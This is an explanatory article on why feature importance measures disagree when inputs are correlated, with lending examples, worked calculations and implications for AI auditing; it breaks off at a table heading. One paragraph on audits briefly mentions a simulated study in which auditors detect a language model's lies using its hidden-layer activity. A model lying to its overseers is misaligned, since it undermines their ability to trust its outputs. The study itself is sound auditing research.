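# Disagreement among feature importance measures and what it means for AI auditing

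## What importance scores measure, and why correlated features matter

Feature importance measures are statistical methods that score each input of a predictive model, with higher scores for inputs that matter more. Banks, regulators, scientists and AI auditors use them to understand the output of models too complicated to read line by line. The many available measures often disagree. When two inputs carry overlapping information, one measure can rank an input first and another can rank it near the bottom, for the same model and data. Estimation error and the analyst's choices cause some of this disagreement, but some would remain even with unlimited data and a careful analyst, because "important" has several meanings and different measures track different ones. Researchers who study neural networks run into similar problems when they score internal parts instead of inputs.

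### A lender with two correlated features

A lender might use a model to decide on loan applications. The model is a rule that a computer has fitted to records of past loans. It uses facts about an applicant, called features, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, to predict the probability of default (failure to repay). Prediction error is the gap between the model's predictions and what borrowers went on to do, averaged over many loans. The lender refuses everyone whose predicted probability is above a cut-off. An auditor then reviews a year of refusals and asks whether income or the ratio drove them.

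The difficulty is that the two features are correlated, meaning that knowing one helps to guess the other. (Strictly, correlation refers to straight-line relationships and "dependence" is the general term, but the looser usage does no harm here.) The link is partly arithmetic. The *Debt-to-income calculator*, a worksheet from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, divides total monthly debt payments by gross monthly income. Someone who pays $2,000 a month on an income of $5,000 has a ratio of 40 percent. If their income rises to $6,250 and their debt payments stay the same, the ratio falls to 32 percent.

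The same problem arises with real refusals. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) analysed more than 30 million US applications for home purchase loans. Among people who applied in 2024 to buy a home to live in, the median income was $104,000 and the median debt-to-income ratio was 41 percent. Refused applicants had a lower median income, $71,000, and a higher median ratio, 48 percent, so a simple comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. Lenders most often name the ratio, which was the main stated reason in 35 percent of refusals. NCRC (2026), a US coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, found it cited in 42 percent of refusals in 2025, though the two counts may not be comparable.

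But the overlap is far from complete. Buyers of second homes had a median income of $235,000, more than double that of owner-occupiers, but their median ratio was only five points lower, presumably because richer people take on bigger debts. The ratio can also change when income does not. In an example from García and Garriga, a borrower earns $6,000 a month, already pays $500 on other debts and wants a $400,000 mortgage. The ratio is 36.4 percent at an interest rate of 3 percent and 52.7 percent at 7 percent. Correlated features like these are difficult for an auditor because they are hard to separate but differ too much to be treated as one feature.

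### One decision or the whole model

An importance score can be local or global. A local score measures how much a feature contributed to one prediction, such as how much the ratio contributed to the refusal of a particular applicant. A global score measures how much a feature contributes to the model's behaviour over a whole population. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "attribution" for the local task of dividing a single prediction into contributions from each feature, and the word is common in the technical literature.

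A feature's global importance can differ a great deal from its importance for an individual applicant without either score being wrong. In the mortgage data, refusal rates stay at about 8 to 10 percent for ratios between 20 and 50 percent. They jump by 15 to 17 percentage points at the 50 percent mark, and lenders refuse more than four in five applicants with ratios above 60 percent. If a model reproduced this pattern, a rise from 30 to 35 percent would mean almost nothing for one applicant, while a rise from 48 to 53 percent could decide another's case. A global score averages over both applicants, so it doesn't show how much the ratio matters for either.

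In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested diagnostic tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models trained on US credit bureau data. They distinguish between explaining a model's prediction for one applicant, its predictions for a group (such as applicants of a certain race) and its predictions overall. Some tools found relevant information for each of these tasks, but no tool did best at all three. FinRegLab, the non-profit behind the study, advises users to interpret the tools' output carefully, particularly because many features in a credit model are correlated.

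### Three questions behind one word

Whether local or global, "income is important" can be an answer to at least three questions.

1. Does this model use income? It does if changing the income figure, with every other input held fixed, changes the model's output for at least some applicants.
2. Does income carry information about the outcome? It does if knowing people's incomes helps to predict who will default.
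3. Would changing income in the world change the outcome? It would if giving people a raise made them less likely to default.

Statisticians classify importance in slightly different ways. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, separate algorithmic, population and causal importance, which correspond roughly to the three questions in order. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, instead ask what it would mean for a feature to be *un*important. Their list is longer because the question about information splits in two. Income may help to predict default when nothing else is known about the applicant, or it may help even when all the other features are known. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know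 which of them are associated with a disease, or whether a particular one is worth measuring given the rest.

In simple cases, all three questions have the same answer, so there is no need to distinguish them. Suppose we replace the debt-to-income ratio in the credit model with the age of the applicant's oldest bank account, and that this age is independent of income in this population. Suppose also that each feature affects default by its own separate amount, that no hidden factor influences both income and default, and that the model fits the data well. If income carries information about default, the model can capture it only by using income, because account age carries no information about income. If income carries no information about default, using it would not improve a well-fitted model's predictions. And because there is no hidden factor, income and default can be linked only if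 income affects default.

Independence alone would not be enough. Raskutti and colleagues and Ewald and colleagues both use the example of two independent fair coins and an outcome that occurs when exactly one lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it, so a perfect model must use both. The causal question needs a separate assumption. The cleanest way to satisfy it is to assign the feature at random, as in a medical trial, but nobody does this with income.

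### How correlation separates the answers

We now return the ratio to the model and assume, for simplicity, that default depends only on the ratio. Income then matters only because it helps to set the ratio. Raskutti and colleagues analyse the general form of this structure, a chain in which one variable affects the outcome entirely through another. We also assume that the lender has two candidate models, one using only the ratio and the other using only income. If income and the ratio are strongly correlated, the two models may predict almost equally well. The answers about income are then as follows.

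| Question about income | Model that uses only the ratio | Model that uses only income |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | No | Yes |
| Does it carry information about default by itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it add information once the ratio is known? | No | No |
| Would a raise make default less likely? | Yes | Yes |

Only the top row depends on which model the lender picked. The other three rows are facts about borrowers and would be the same if the lender had no model. A finding about one model therefore does not carry over to another, even one that predicts equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) explain in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that one analyst's model may rely on entirely different information from another's, with almost no difference in accuracy. For this reason, they prefer to speak of a model's "reliance" on a feature rather than the feature's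 "importance".

The left-hand column could also mislead applicants. The model ignores income, so changing the income field on the form without changing the ratio would not affect the decision. But a real raise lowers the ratio, which can turn a refusal into an approval. Income can therefore play no part in the model's decision even when a higher income would have got the applicant the loan.

A model can also use a feature that adds no accuracy. If two credit bureaus report the same income figure and the model averages the two, it uses both, since changing either one alone would shift the prediction. Yet the lender could drop either figure and refit the model without losing accuracy. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the first bureau's figure is important and both be right, if one measures its effect on the prediction and the other measures the accuracy lost by refitting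 without it.

In actual lending, unlike in the chain, income carries some information beyond the ratio. García and Garriga describe the ratio as the main route by which income affects a credit decision, but they add that income is correlated with things missing from the public records, such as savings and job stability. A raise would not necessarily affect the decision as much as these correlations suggest, because it does not make a job more secure. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods yield associations, which can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that users rarely state.

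Whether importance scores should describe the model or the data depends on what the person using them wants to learn. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast an applicant refused by a bank, who wants to know about the particular model the bank used, with a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, who uses a model only to learn about the cells. They also trained a model to predict deaths among about 25,000 people in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. One common way of computing importance scores still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use. Such a result can be useful for the biologist's purpose, but it is false as a statement about what the model uses.

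### What an audit claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets some standard. An audit may include evaluation, which measures properties of a system, and verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true.

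Companies can audit themselves, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely publish the results. External auditors include audit firms, standards bodies, researchers, civil society groups and government bodies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered had no independent external auditor and were closer to evaluations. Audits also vary in scope. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but these would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a favourable review would provide little evidence about how a model works.

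An audit claim is a statement about a particular system that the auditor supports with evidence and that other people are meant to rely on. Some claims concern decisions, such as "the debt-to-income ratio was the main reason for this refusal" or "the model does not use race". A model with no race feature can still produce refusals that differ by race if other features act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about race. The claim that the model does not use race answers the first of the three questions, but readers can easily take it to mean that refusals are unrelated to race, which would be an answer to the second.

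Other claims concern a model's internals, the computation between input and output. They matter most for large neural networks, where an auditor may want to know whether a harmless-looking answer was produced in a harmless way. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of both kinds. In one, the auditor estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. In another, the auditor had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie, using evidence that ranged from the text alone to the activity of the network's hidden layers. More data and computing power did most to improve the estimate of the group gap. Access to internals was crucial for detecting lies, although a single hidden layer gave most of the benefit. If an auditor then claims that a certain component of the network is responsible for the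 lying, that is also an importance claim and needs the same care about which question it answers.

### Four measures

Four kinds of score come up most often when the claim is about features.

- Model weights are the numbers by which a simple model multiplies its features, and analysts read a large weight as a sign of importance.
- Permutation importance is the rise in a fixed model's error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases, so that each applicant gets a random other applicant's income.
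- Removal importance, also known as LOCO (leave one covariate out), is the rise in error when the analyst drops a feature and trains the model again without it.
- A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features, starting from none.

These measures can disagree even on ordinary data. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a model to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, such as temperature, season and humidity, and computes permutation importance and removal importance. Both measures place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six, but in different orders, so the data scientist gets two answers about which feature matters most for rentals. Ewald and colleagues explain that the two scores reflect different kinds of association between a feature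 and the outcome, and that no single score can give insight into more than one kind.

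## One small model on which the measures give different rankings

The bicycle example of Ewald and colleagues used 731 days of records and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Some of the disagreement between the two scores could have come from limited data or from the way the forest was fitted. The model below has three features and is small enough to solve by hand, which rules out both explanations. Everything about it is known, yet the four measures rank its features in three different orders.

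### The model

Suppose that a lender wants to predict Y, its loss on a loan, and that the true relationship is

Y = X1 + 0·X2 + 0.6·X3 + noise

Here X1 could be the debt-to-income ratio, X2 income with its sign reversed (so that it rises with X1), and X3 the length of the loan. Each feature is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. All three follow bell curves. The noise is the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict, and its size does not matter here.

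The weights, written β, are 1, 0 and 0.6. We suppose the lender has found the exact formula, so its model f predicts X1 + 0.6·X3 and does not use X2. A correlation of 0.9 between income and the ratio is probably stronger than in real lending, but it makes the conflict between the measures easy to see.

With a correlation of 0.9, the best guess of X1 from X2 is 0.9·X2. That guess accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance of X1 and leaves the other 0.19 unexplained.

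### Four calculations

The squared weights are 1² = 1 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for X3. Squaring removes the sign and puts the weights on the same scale as squared error. Verdinelli and Wasserman regard the squared weight as the natural measure of importance in a linear model, though they concede this is debatable.

Permutation importance compares the fixed model's error before and after shuffling. With E for the average over all borrowers, its definition is

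permutation importance of Xj = E(Y − f(X with Xj shuffled))² − E(Y − f(X))²

Before shuffling, the only error is the noise. After shuffling X1, each borrower has some other borrower's value, X1′, so the prediction moves by β(X1′ − X1). X1′ and X1 are independent and each has variance 1, so their difference has variance 2. The noise adds the same amount to the squared error before and after shuffling, so the error rises by 2β² on average. If the feature's variance is not 1, the increase is 2β²Var(Xj). The scores are 2 for X1, 0 for X2 and 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 for X3.

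Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved this formula, along with a more general one for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. The correlation between X1 and X2 appears nowhere in it. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the matching result for a linear model fitted to a finite sample, averaged over the possible shuffles. They also simulated ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9, and the fitted linear models kept the features in the right order. (Random forests and neural networks did not, because shuffling forces them to predict for combinations of values they have hardly seen.)

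Removal importance lets the lender refit:

removal importance of Xj = E(Y − best prediction without Xj)² − E(Y − best prediction with all features)²

Without X1, the best available model is 0.9·X2 + 0.6·X3. The weight on X2 rises from 0 to 0.9 because X2 now stands in for X1. The new model misses only the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict, so the error rises by 0.19. In general, as Verdinelli and Wasserman show, the score in a linear model is β² times the variance of Xj that the other features cannot predict. X2 scores 0 × 0.19 = 0. X3 scores 0.36 × 1 = 0.36, because the other two features do not help predict it.

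For the Shapley value we first have to decide what a set of features is worth. A common choice is v(S), the variance of Y that the best prediction from the set S explains. X1 alone explains 1, X2 alone explains 0.81 and X3 alone explains 0.36. X1 and X2 together still explain only 1, since X2 adds nothing once X1 is known. X2 and X3 explain 1.17, and any set with both X1 and X3 explains 1.36, which is everything except the noise. Then

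Shapley value of Xj = average, over all orders, of v(Xj and the features before it) − v(the features before it)

Three features have six possible orders. In three of them, X1 comes before X2 and adds 1, and X2 then adds 0. In the other three, X2 comes first and adds 0.81, and X1 adds the remaining 0.19. So X1 averages (1 + 0.19)/2 = 0.595 and X2 averages (0.81 + 0)/2 = 0.405. X3 adds 0.36 in every order. The three values sum to 1.36.

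This is the conditional Shapley value, which uses the information X2 contains about X1 when X1 is absent. The marginal version ignores the correlation and would give X2 a value of zero.

Iooss and Prieur (2017) solved almost the same problem in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. For a model that uses one of two features with correlation ρ, they obtain 1 − ρ²/2 for the used feature and ρ²/2 for the unused one, or 0.595 and 0.405 when ρ is 0.9. A 1993 decomposition, which Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) build on in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, gives the same two values by a different method. It turns X1 and X2 into two uncorrelated features, which score 0.718 and 0.282, and then divides those scores between X1 and X2 according to how much each contributed to the uncorrelated features.

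| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | X1, X3, X2 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | X1, X3, X2 |
| Removal importance | 0.19 | 0 | 0.36 | X3, X1, X2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.36 | X1, X2, X3 |

### Where the 0.81 goes

The rows use different scales, so only the rankings can be compared across them. X1 ranks first on three measures but below X3 on removal. X2, which the model never uses, ranks last on three measures and second on the fourth.

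The rankings differ because the measures treat the variance that X1 and X2 share differently. Of the variance that X1 explains, 0.19 is available only from X1, and 0.81 is available from either X1 or X2. The squared weight counts all of the 0.81 towards X1, since the formula uses X1. Removal counts it towards neither feature, since the lender can lose either one and still have the other. Shapley values split it equally, 0.405 each. X3 shares nothing with the other features, so its score is 0.36 under every measure except permutation importance, which doubles it.

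This also explains why removal scores can look too small. They sum to 0.55, although the features together explain 1.36. Dropping X1 reduces the amount explained by 0.19 and dropping X2 has no effect, but dropping both reduces it by 1. An auditor who used the removal column to decide which features the lender could safely drop would be right about any one feature but would badly underestimate the effect of dropping X1 and X2 together.

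Ordinary regression output contains both of the main rankings. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) links permutation importance to the weights and removal importance to the t-statistics, which divide each weight by its standard error. With 1,000 loans and a noise variance of 1, the t-statistics in this model would be about 14 for X1 and 19 for X3, even though X1 has the larger weight.

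Most of the controversy is about the 0.405 for X2. According to *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), engineers who study the sensitivity of simulations call credit given to an unused feature "Shapley's joke". Such credit breaks the rule that a feature with a weight of zero should have an importance of zero, which *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls the exclusion property. The 2022 paper proposes a different way of dividing the shared variance that follows this rule. In our example, it would give X2 nothing and X1 the full 1.

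Verdinelli and Wasserman object to Shapley values more broadly. They see no reason to average over every subset of features when most subsets make poor models, and they find the resulting number hard to interpret. The example supports their second objection. Adding X2 improves the prediction by either 0.81 or nothing, depending on whether the model already includes X1, so X2's Shapley value of 0.405 matches neither case.

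On the other side, Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, consider two features that are exact functions of each other. The output is then as much a function of the first as of the second, whatever weights the formula gives them. Shapley values give the two features equal scores, which seems reasonable in this case. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, write that shared credit for a proxy "is not an error".

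Both sides have a point, because they are judging different claims. It is true that X2 carries information about losses, and the 0.405 supports this. Ewald and colleagues prove that, if a model predicts as well as possible, a feature with a non-zero conditional Shapley value is associated with the outcome given at least some subset of the other features. For X2 that subset can be empty, because X2 is associated with losses on its own. The claim that the lender's model uses X2 is false, and a conditional Shapley value of any size is no evidence for it.

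### Changing the correlation and the units

If the correlation between X1 and X2 falls to 0, the shared part vanishes. Removal importance and Shapley values then both equal the squared weights, which are 1, 0 and 0.36 for X1, X2 and X3. Permutation importance is still double the squared weights. All four rankings are then X1, X3, X2.

At a correlation of 0.5, every measure still ranks the features in the same order. Removal gives X1 a score of 0.75 and Shapley values give X2 only 0.125, while X3 scores 0.36 on both. Removal ranks X3 above X1 once 1 − ρ² drops below 0.36, at a correlation of 0.8. Shapley values rank X2 above X3 once ρ²/2 exceeds 0.36, at about 0.85. These thresholds depend on the weight of X3. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the removal ranking would change at a correlation of about 0.44. So there is no general level of correlation below which an auditor can ignore the problem.

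Independence is enough to make the measures agree here only because the features' effects add up, unlike those of the two coins in the earlier example. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give a similar case in which the outcome is the product of two independent features plus noise, and a third feature is a proxy for the first. When the proxy's correlation with the first feature is 0.9, the removal scores are 0.19 for the first feature, 1 for the second and 0 for the proxy. The proxy still has a Shapley value of 0.135, because it helps predict the outcome when the second feature is known and the first is not.

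Published papers also appear to disagree about whether correlation between features affects permutation importance, because they hold different things fixed. Bladen and colleagues keep the weights constant, as we did above, and say that correlation has no effect apart from any effect on a feature's variance. Gregorutti and colleagues show the score falling as correlation between features rises, but they keep each feature's correlation with the outcome constant, so the weights have to change.

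Suppose that X1 and X2 each have a correlation of 0.6 with an outcome of variance 1, and that an independent X3 has a correlation of 0.4 with it. If X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, each has a permutation importance of 0.72, compared with 0.32 for X3. If they are correlated at 0.9, the best model splits their overlapping contribution between them, which reduces each weight β from 0.6 to about 0.32. The formula for permutation importance, 2β²Var(Xj), is the same in both cases, but the smaller β lowers the importance of X1 and X2 to 0.20 each, so X3 ranks first.

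Changing a feature's units changes its squared weight but not the other measures. Suppose that the lender records X3 in units ten times as large, as when millimetres become centimetres. The values shrink to a tenth, so the weight must grow from 0.6 to 6 to keep the predictions the same. The squared weight of X3 is now 36, which puts X3 first on that measure. The variance of X3 has dropped to 0.01, so permutation importance is still 2 × 36 × 0.01 = 0.72, and removal importance is still 36 × 0.01 = 0.36. Owen and Prieur show that Shapley values stay the same under any reversible rescaling of a feature, not just a change of units. Analysts can stop units from affecting the weights by standardising, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance). The example began with standardised features, so its weights were comparable.

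### The question behind each row

A squared weight measures how strongly the model's output responds when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The zero for X2 means that changing the income figure would not change the prediction if the ratio stayed the same. Income can still affect the prediction through the ratio.

Permutation importance measures how much less accurate this model's predictions would be if one feature's values became meaningless. This matters to a lender whose data supplier might fail. If the supplier assigned X1 values to the wrong borrowers and nobody noticed, the average squared error would rise by 2. If the lender noticed and used the average value of X1 for everyone without retraining, the error would rise by 1. If it had time to drop X1 and refit the model, the error would rise by only 0.19. The increase in error from losing the same feature therefore depends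 on how the lender can respond. Bladen and colleagues describe permutation importance as a measure of "predictive sensitivity" and removal importance as a measure of "model necessity", and they decline to call either the better notion of importance.

Removal importance is the right measure for a lender deciding whether to keep paying for a feature. Du and colleagues recommend scores of this kind for choosing, buying or compressing features, where features that overlap really are redundant. They think these scores are less suitable for describing which features carry the predictive signal, since two features that carry the same signal can both score close to zero.

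The Shapley row answers that descriptive question by averaging each feature's contribution over the possible sets of other known features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen prefer it when several correlated measurements reflect the same underlying thing and someone has to divide the credit among them. A lender with three noisy measures of financial strain, for example, might want all three to show up as important. The simplest measure of whether X2 is useful when nothing else is available is the variance it explains alone, v(X2) = 0.81, which is not in the table.

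None of the rows answers the causal question, because the same pattern among borrowers could arise from several different causal arrangements.

### Why more data would not settle it

We calculated each score in the table exactly from given weights, variances and correlation, so the scores are unaffected by sampling error, poor model fit, or chance in the shuffling or retraining.

With real data, each score would have some error. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split that error into two parts, one from the fitted model's failure to match the best possible model and one from calculating the score on a limited sample. More data usually shrinks both, but each estimate moves towards its own target, which for X1 is 0.19 under removal and 0.595 under Shapley. A larger sample can therefore make the conflict clearer. With 50 loans, an analyst might attribute the different rankings of X1 and X3 to chance.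 With 100,000 loans and a noise variance of 1, the t-statistics would be about 138 and 190, and the analyst could be nearly certain that X3 ranks above X1 on removal and below it on permutation.

Changing what one of the scores measures can make them agree. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) defines a version of removal importance as the score a feature would have if it were independent of the others. In our example it gives 1, 0 and 0.36, the same as the squared weights. But the new score is much harder to estimate, because it depends on predictions for combinations such as a high X1 with a low X2, which hardly any borrowers have at a correlation of 0.9. It also no longer measures the loss in predictive performance from dropping X1, which is still 0.19.

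Raskutti and colleagues conclude that analysts should not swap one importance method for another, or test one against another, unless both are known to measure the same notion of relevance. On this model, the squared weights and removal importance give different results for X1, so an analyst who treats either one as the truth would judge the other to be wrong.

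## Weights and split counts, and how retraining reorders them

In the three-feature example, the lender knew the true formula. A real lender has to estimate the weights from past loans, and correlation makes this harder. If X1 and X2 almost always rise and fall together, few loans show what happens to losses when one changes and the other stays the same. The lender can estimate the combined effect of the two features fairly easily, but has more trouble dividing it between them.

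### Why the weights are hard to pin down

For ordinary regression, a textbook formula gives the variance of an estimated weight, meaning how much it would vary from one sample of loans to another:

variance of the weight on Xj = σ² / (n × Var(Xj) × (1 − R²))

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of loans, and R² is the share of Xj's variance that the other features predict. Correlation enters only through the factor 1/(1 − R²), called the variance inflation factor. With a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, R² is 0.81 and the factor is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The lender would need about 5.3 times as many loans to estimate the weight on X1 as precisely as if the two features were independent.

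Nearly all of the extra uncertainty is about how the weight is split between X1 and X2. At a correlation of 0.9, the sum of the two estimated weights has a variance of about 1.05σ²/n, while their difference has a variance of 20σ²/n. With 50 loans and a noise variance of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.63 around its true value of 1. X2 would get a larger estimated weight than X1 in roughly 6 percent of such samples, even though X2's true weight is zero. With 1,000 loans, this reversal would almost never happen.

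More data would not settle the order if the true weights were equal. The two estimates would get closer as the sample grew, but one would always be slightly larger, and each feature would come first about half the time.

Weights can also differ between similarly accurate models without any sampling error. Suppose the lender moves half of X1's weight to X2, making the model 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.6·X3. The average squared error rises only from 1 to 1.05. The lender might well consider the two models equally good, although one ignores X2 and the other relies on it as much as on X1. Researchers call a collection of models that predict about equally well a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

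### Ridge, Lasso and boosted trees

Which of these models the lender gets often depends on the fitting method. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and Lasso adds one proportional to the sum of their absolute values. Suppose two features are near-copies and need a combined weight of 1. An even split gives a sum of squares of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, compared with 1 for putting all the weight on one feature, so ridge spreads the weight. The sum of absolute values is 1 either way, so splitting the weight doesn't reduce the Lasso penalty. Lasso tends to keep whichever feature predicts slightly better in the sample and set the other's weight to zero.

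In the lender's example, with unlimited data and a penalty strength of 0.5, ridge gives X1, X2 and X3 weights of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.40. Lasso gives 0.75, 0 and 0.35. If the lender raises the ridge penalty to 2, the weights become 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20, and X2 overtakes X3. Both ridge models use X2 and the Lasso model does not, so an auditor who said that the lender's model uses income would be right only if the lender had used ridge.

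A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, such as whether the debt-to-income ratio is above 43 percent. Gradient boosting fits many trees in sequence, each to the earlier trees' remaining errors. Boosted trees have no weights to compare, but one common importance score is the split count, the number of splits that use a feature.

The sequence matters when features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the feature chosen first gains a lasting advantage. If the first tree splits on the ratio, it removes part of the signal that the ratio shares with income. The ratio then fits the remaining errors slightly better than income does, so later trees tend to split on it again. To test this, they simulated groups of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9 and scored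 them with SHAP, the most widely used family of methods for computing Shapley values for a model's predictions. In a single boosted model, the top feature's share of its group's importance kept growing as they added trees. That share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the scores. Building a bigger model made the problem worse, and a single model with about 15,000 trees produced the least reproducible rankings of any method they tried.

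In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads derive the size of this advantage. They predict that the first feature chosen will get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as any other feature in its group, or 5.26 times as many at a correlation (ρ) of 0.9. When they counted splits at that correlation in models built with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees three levels deep and 2.49 for trees ten levels deep. The advantage appeared at all three depths but was much smaller than predicted. In a group of five features, the highest of these ratios, 2.49, would give the first feature only about 38 percent of the group's splits.

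### High scores for uninformative features

In the lender's model, X2 carried information about losses but had no weight. The reverse can also happen. Let S (the signal) and N (the noise) be independent, each with variance 1, and suppose that

X1 = S + N, X2 = N, Y = S

The best model is X1 − X2, which recovers Y exactly. X2 has a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as X1's, although its correlation with Y is zero. Statisticians call X2 a suppressor because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may still need age to determine whether a reading is high.

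All four measures from the lender's example give X2 some credit:

| Measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Removal importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Variance of Y explained alone | 0.5 | 0 |

Haufe and colleagues list many popular methods that assign importance to suppressors, including SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) and several gradient-based methods. The usual tests would not reveal this, because they typically remove the features with high scores and check whether the predictions get worse. Removing X2 does make them worse, so a method that assigns importance to X2 passes.

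They also question whether the model "uses" X2 at all, since its output is S, which is independent of X2. If X2 were a protected characteristic, a high score might only mean that the model was removing X2's influence from another feature. But changing X2 while holding X1 fixed would change the prediction, so the model does use X2 in the sense defined earlier. The mistake is to infer from a high score that the feature by itself helps predict the outcome.

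The same research group has proposed counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This criterion would rule out suppressors, but if it is applied to each feature separately, it would also rule out both coins in the example where the outcome depends on whether exactly one lands heads.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a more serious failure in image models. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. They scored 0.92 for accuracy on similarly watermarked photographs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.79 when the watermark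 was equally common on cats and dogs.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test photographs with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance each method gave the watermark area. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained more than 45 percent of the variation in this score, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3 percent. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

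Adding watermarks lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.87 even in networks trained without them, so it is fair for the scores to assign the watermark some importance in those networks too. But an auditor could hardly have used these scores to tell which networks relied on the watermark. The finding may not carry over to credit models, whose features have nothing like visible edges.

### Why one ranking cannot fit every good model

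Caraker and colleagues ask whether a feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in the model. The scores themselves may still misrepresent what the model computes, as the watermark experiment illustrates. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

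Their proof that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful supposes that training can produce one model that scores income above the ratio and another that scores the ratio above income. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But that model scores the ratio higher, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

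This argument uses only the fact that one list cannot match two lists that differ, not any property of correlation, accuracy or SHAP. Its practical interest therefore depends on how often training produces models that rank features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues identify one situation in which such models must exist. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model that has the same expected error and ranks the two in reverse order, though real features are seldom exactly interchangeable.

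The researchers proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The proof assumes only that the two opposed models exist. To derive their numerical bounds, including the ratio of 5.26, they added axioms about boosting, including a formula for the split counts and the assumption that a feature's score is proportional to its count. Lean can verify what follows from these axioms but not whether boosting software satisfies them. The measured ratios of about 1.3 to 2.5 show that it satisfies them only loosely, and Caraker and colleagues describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

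They also give an infinite ratio for Lasso at any positive correlation, because they assume it always keeps exactly one feature from a group. This assumption is too strong, since with unlimited data and two equally useful features correlated at 0.9, Lasso gives both the same weight.

### How often retraining changes the order

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the rest about which feature had the higher SHAP score. By this test, 52 datasets (68 percent) were unstable.

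Their introduction misdescribes this as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. The survey counted a dataset if any pair of features in the ranking was unstable. A dataset with more features has more pairs, which may be why the rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the others. However, 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair, so the survey probably missed some datasets that meet its definition.

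The results for individual pairs of features are more informative. The table shows how often retraining reversed each pair's order. The maximum is 50 percent, which means the order is random. In the tumour data, "worst" means the largest values in a sample.

| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
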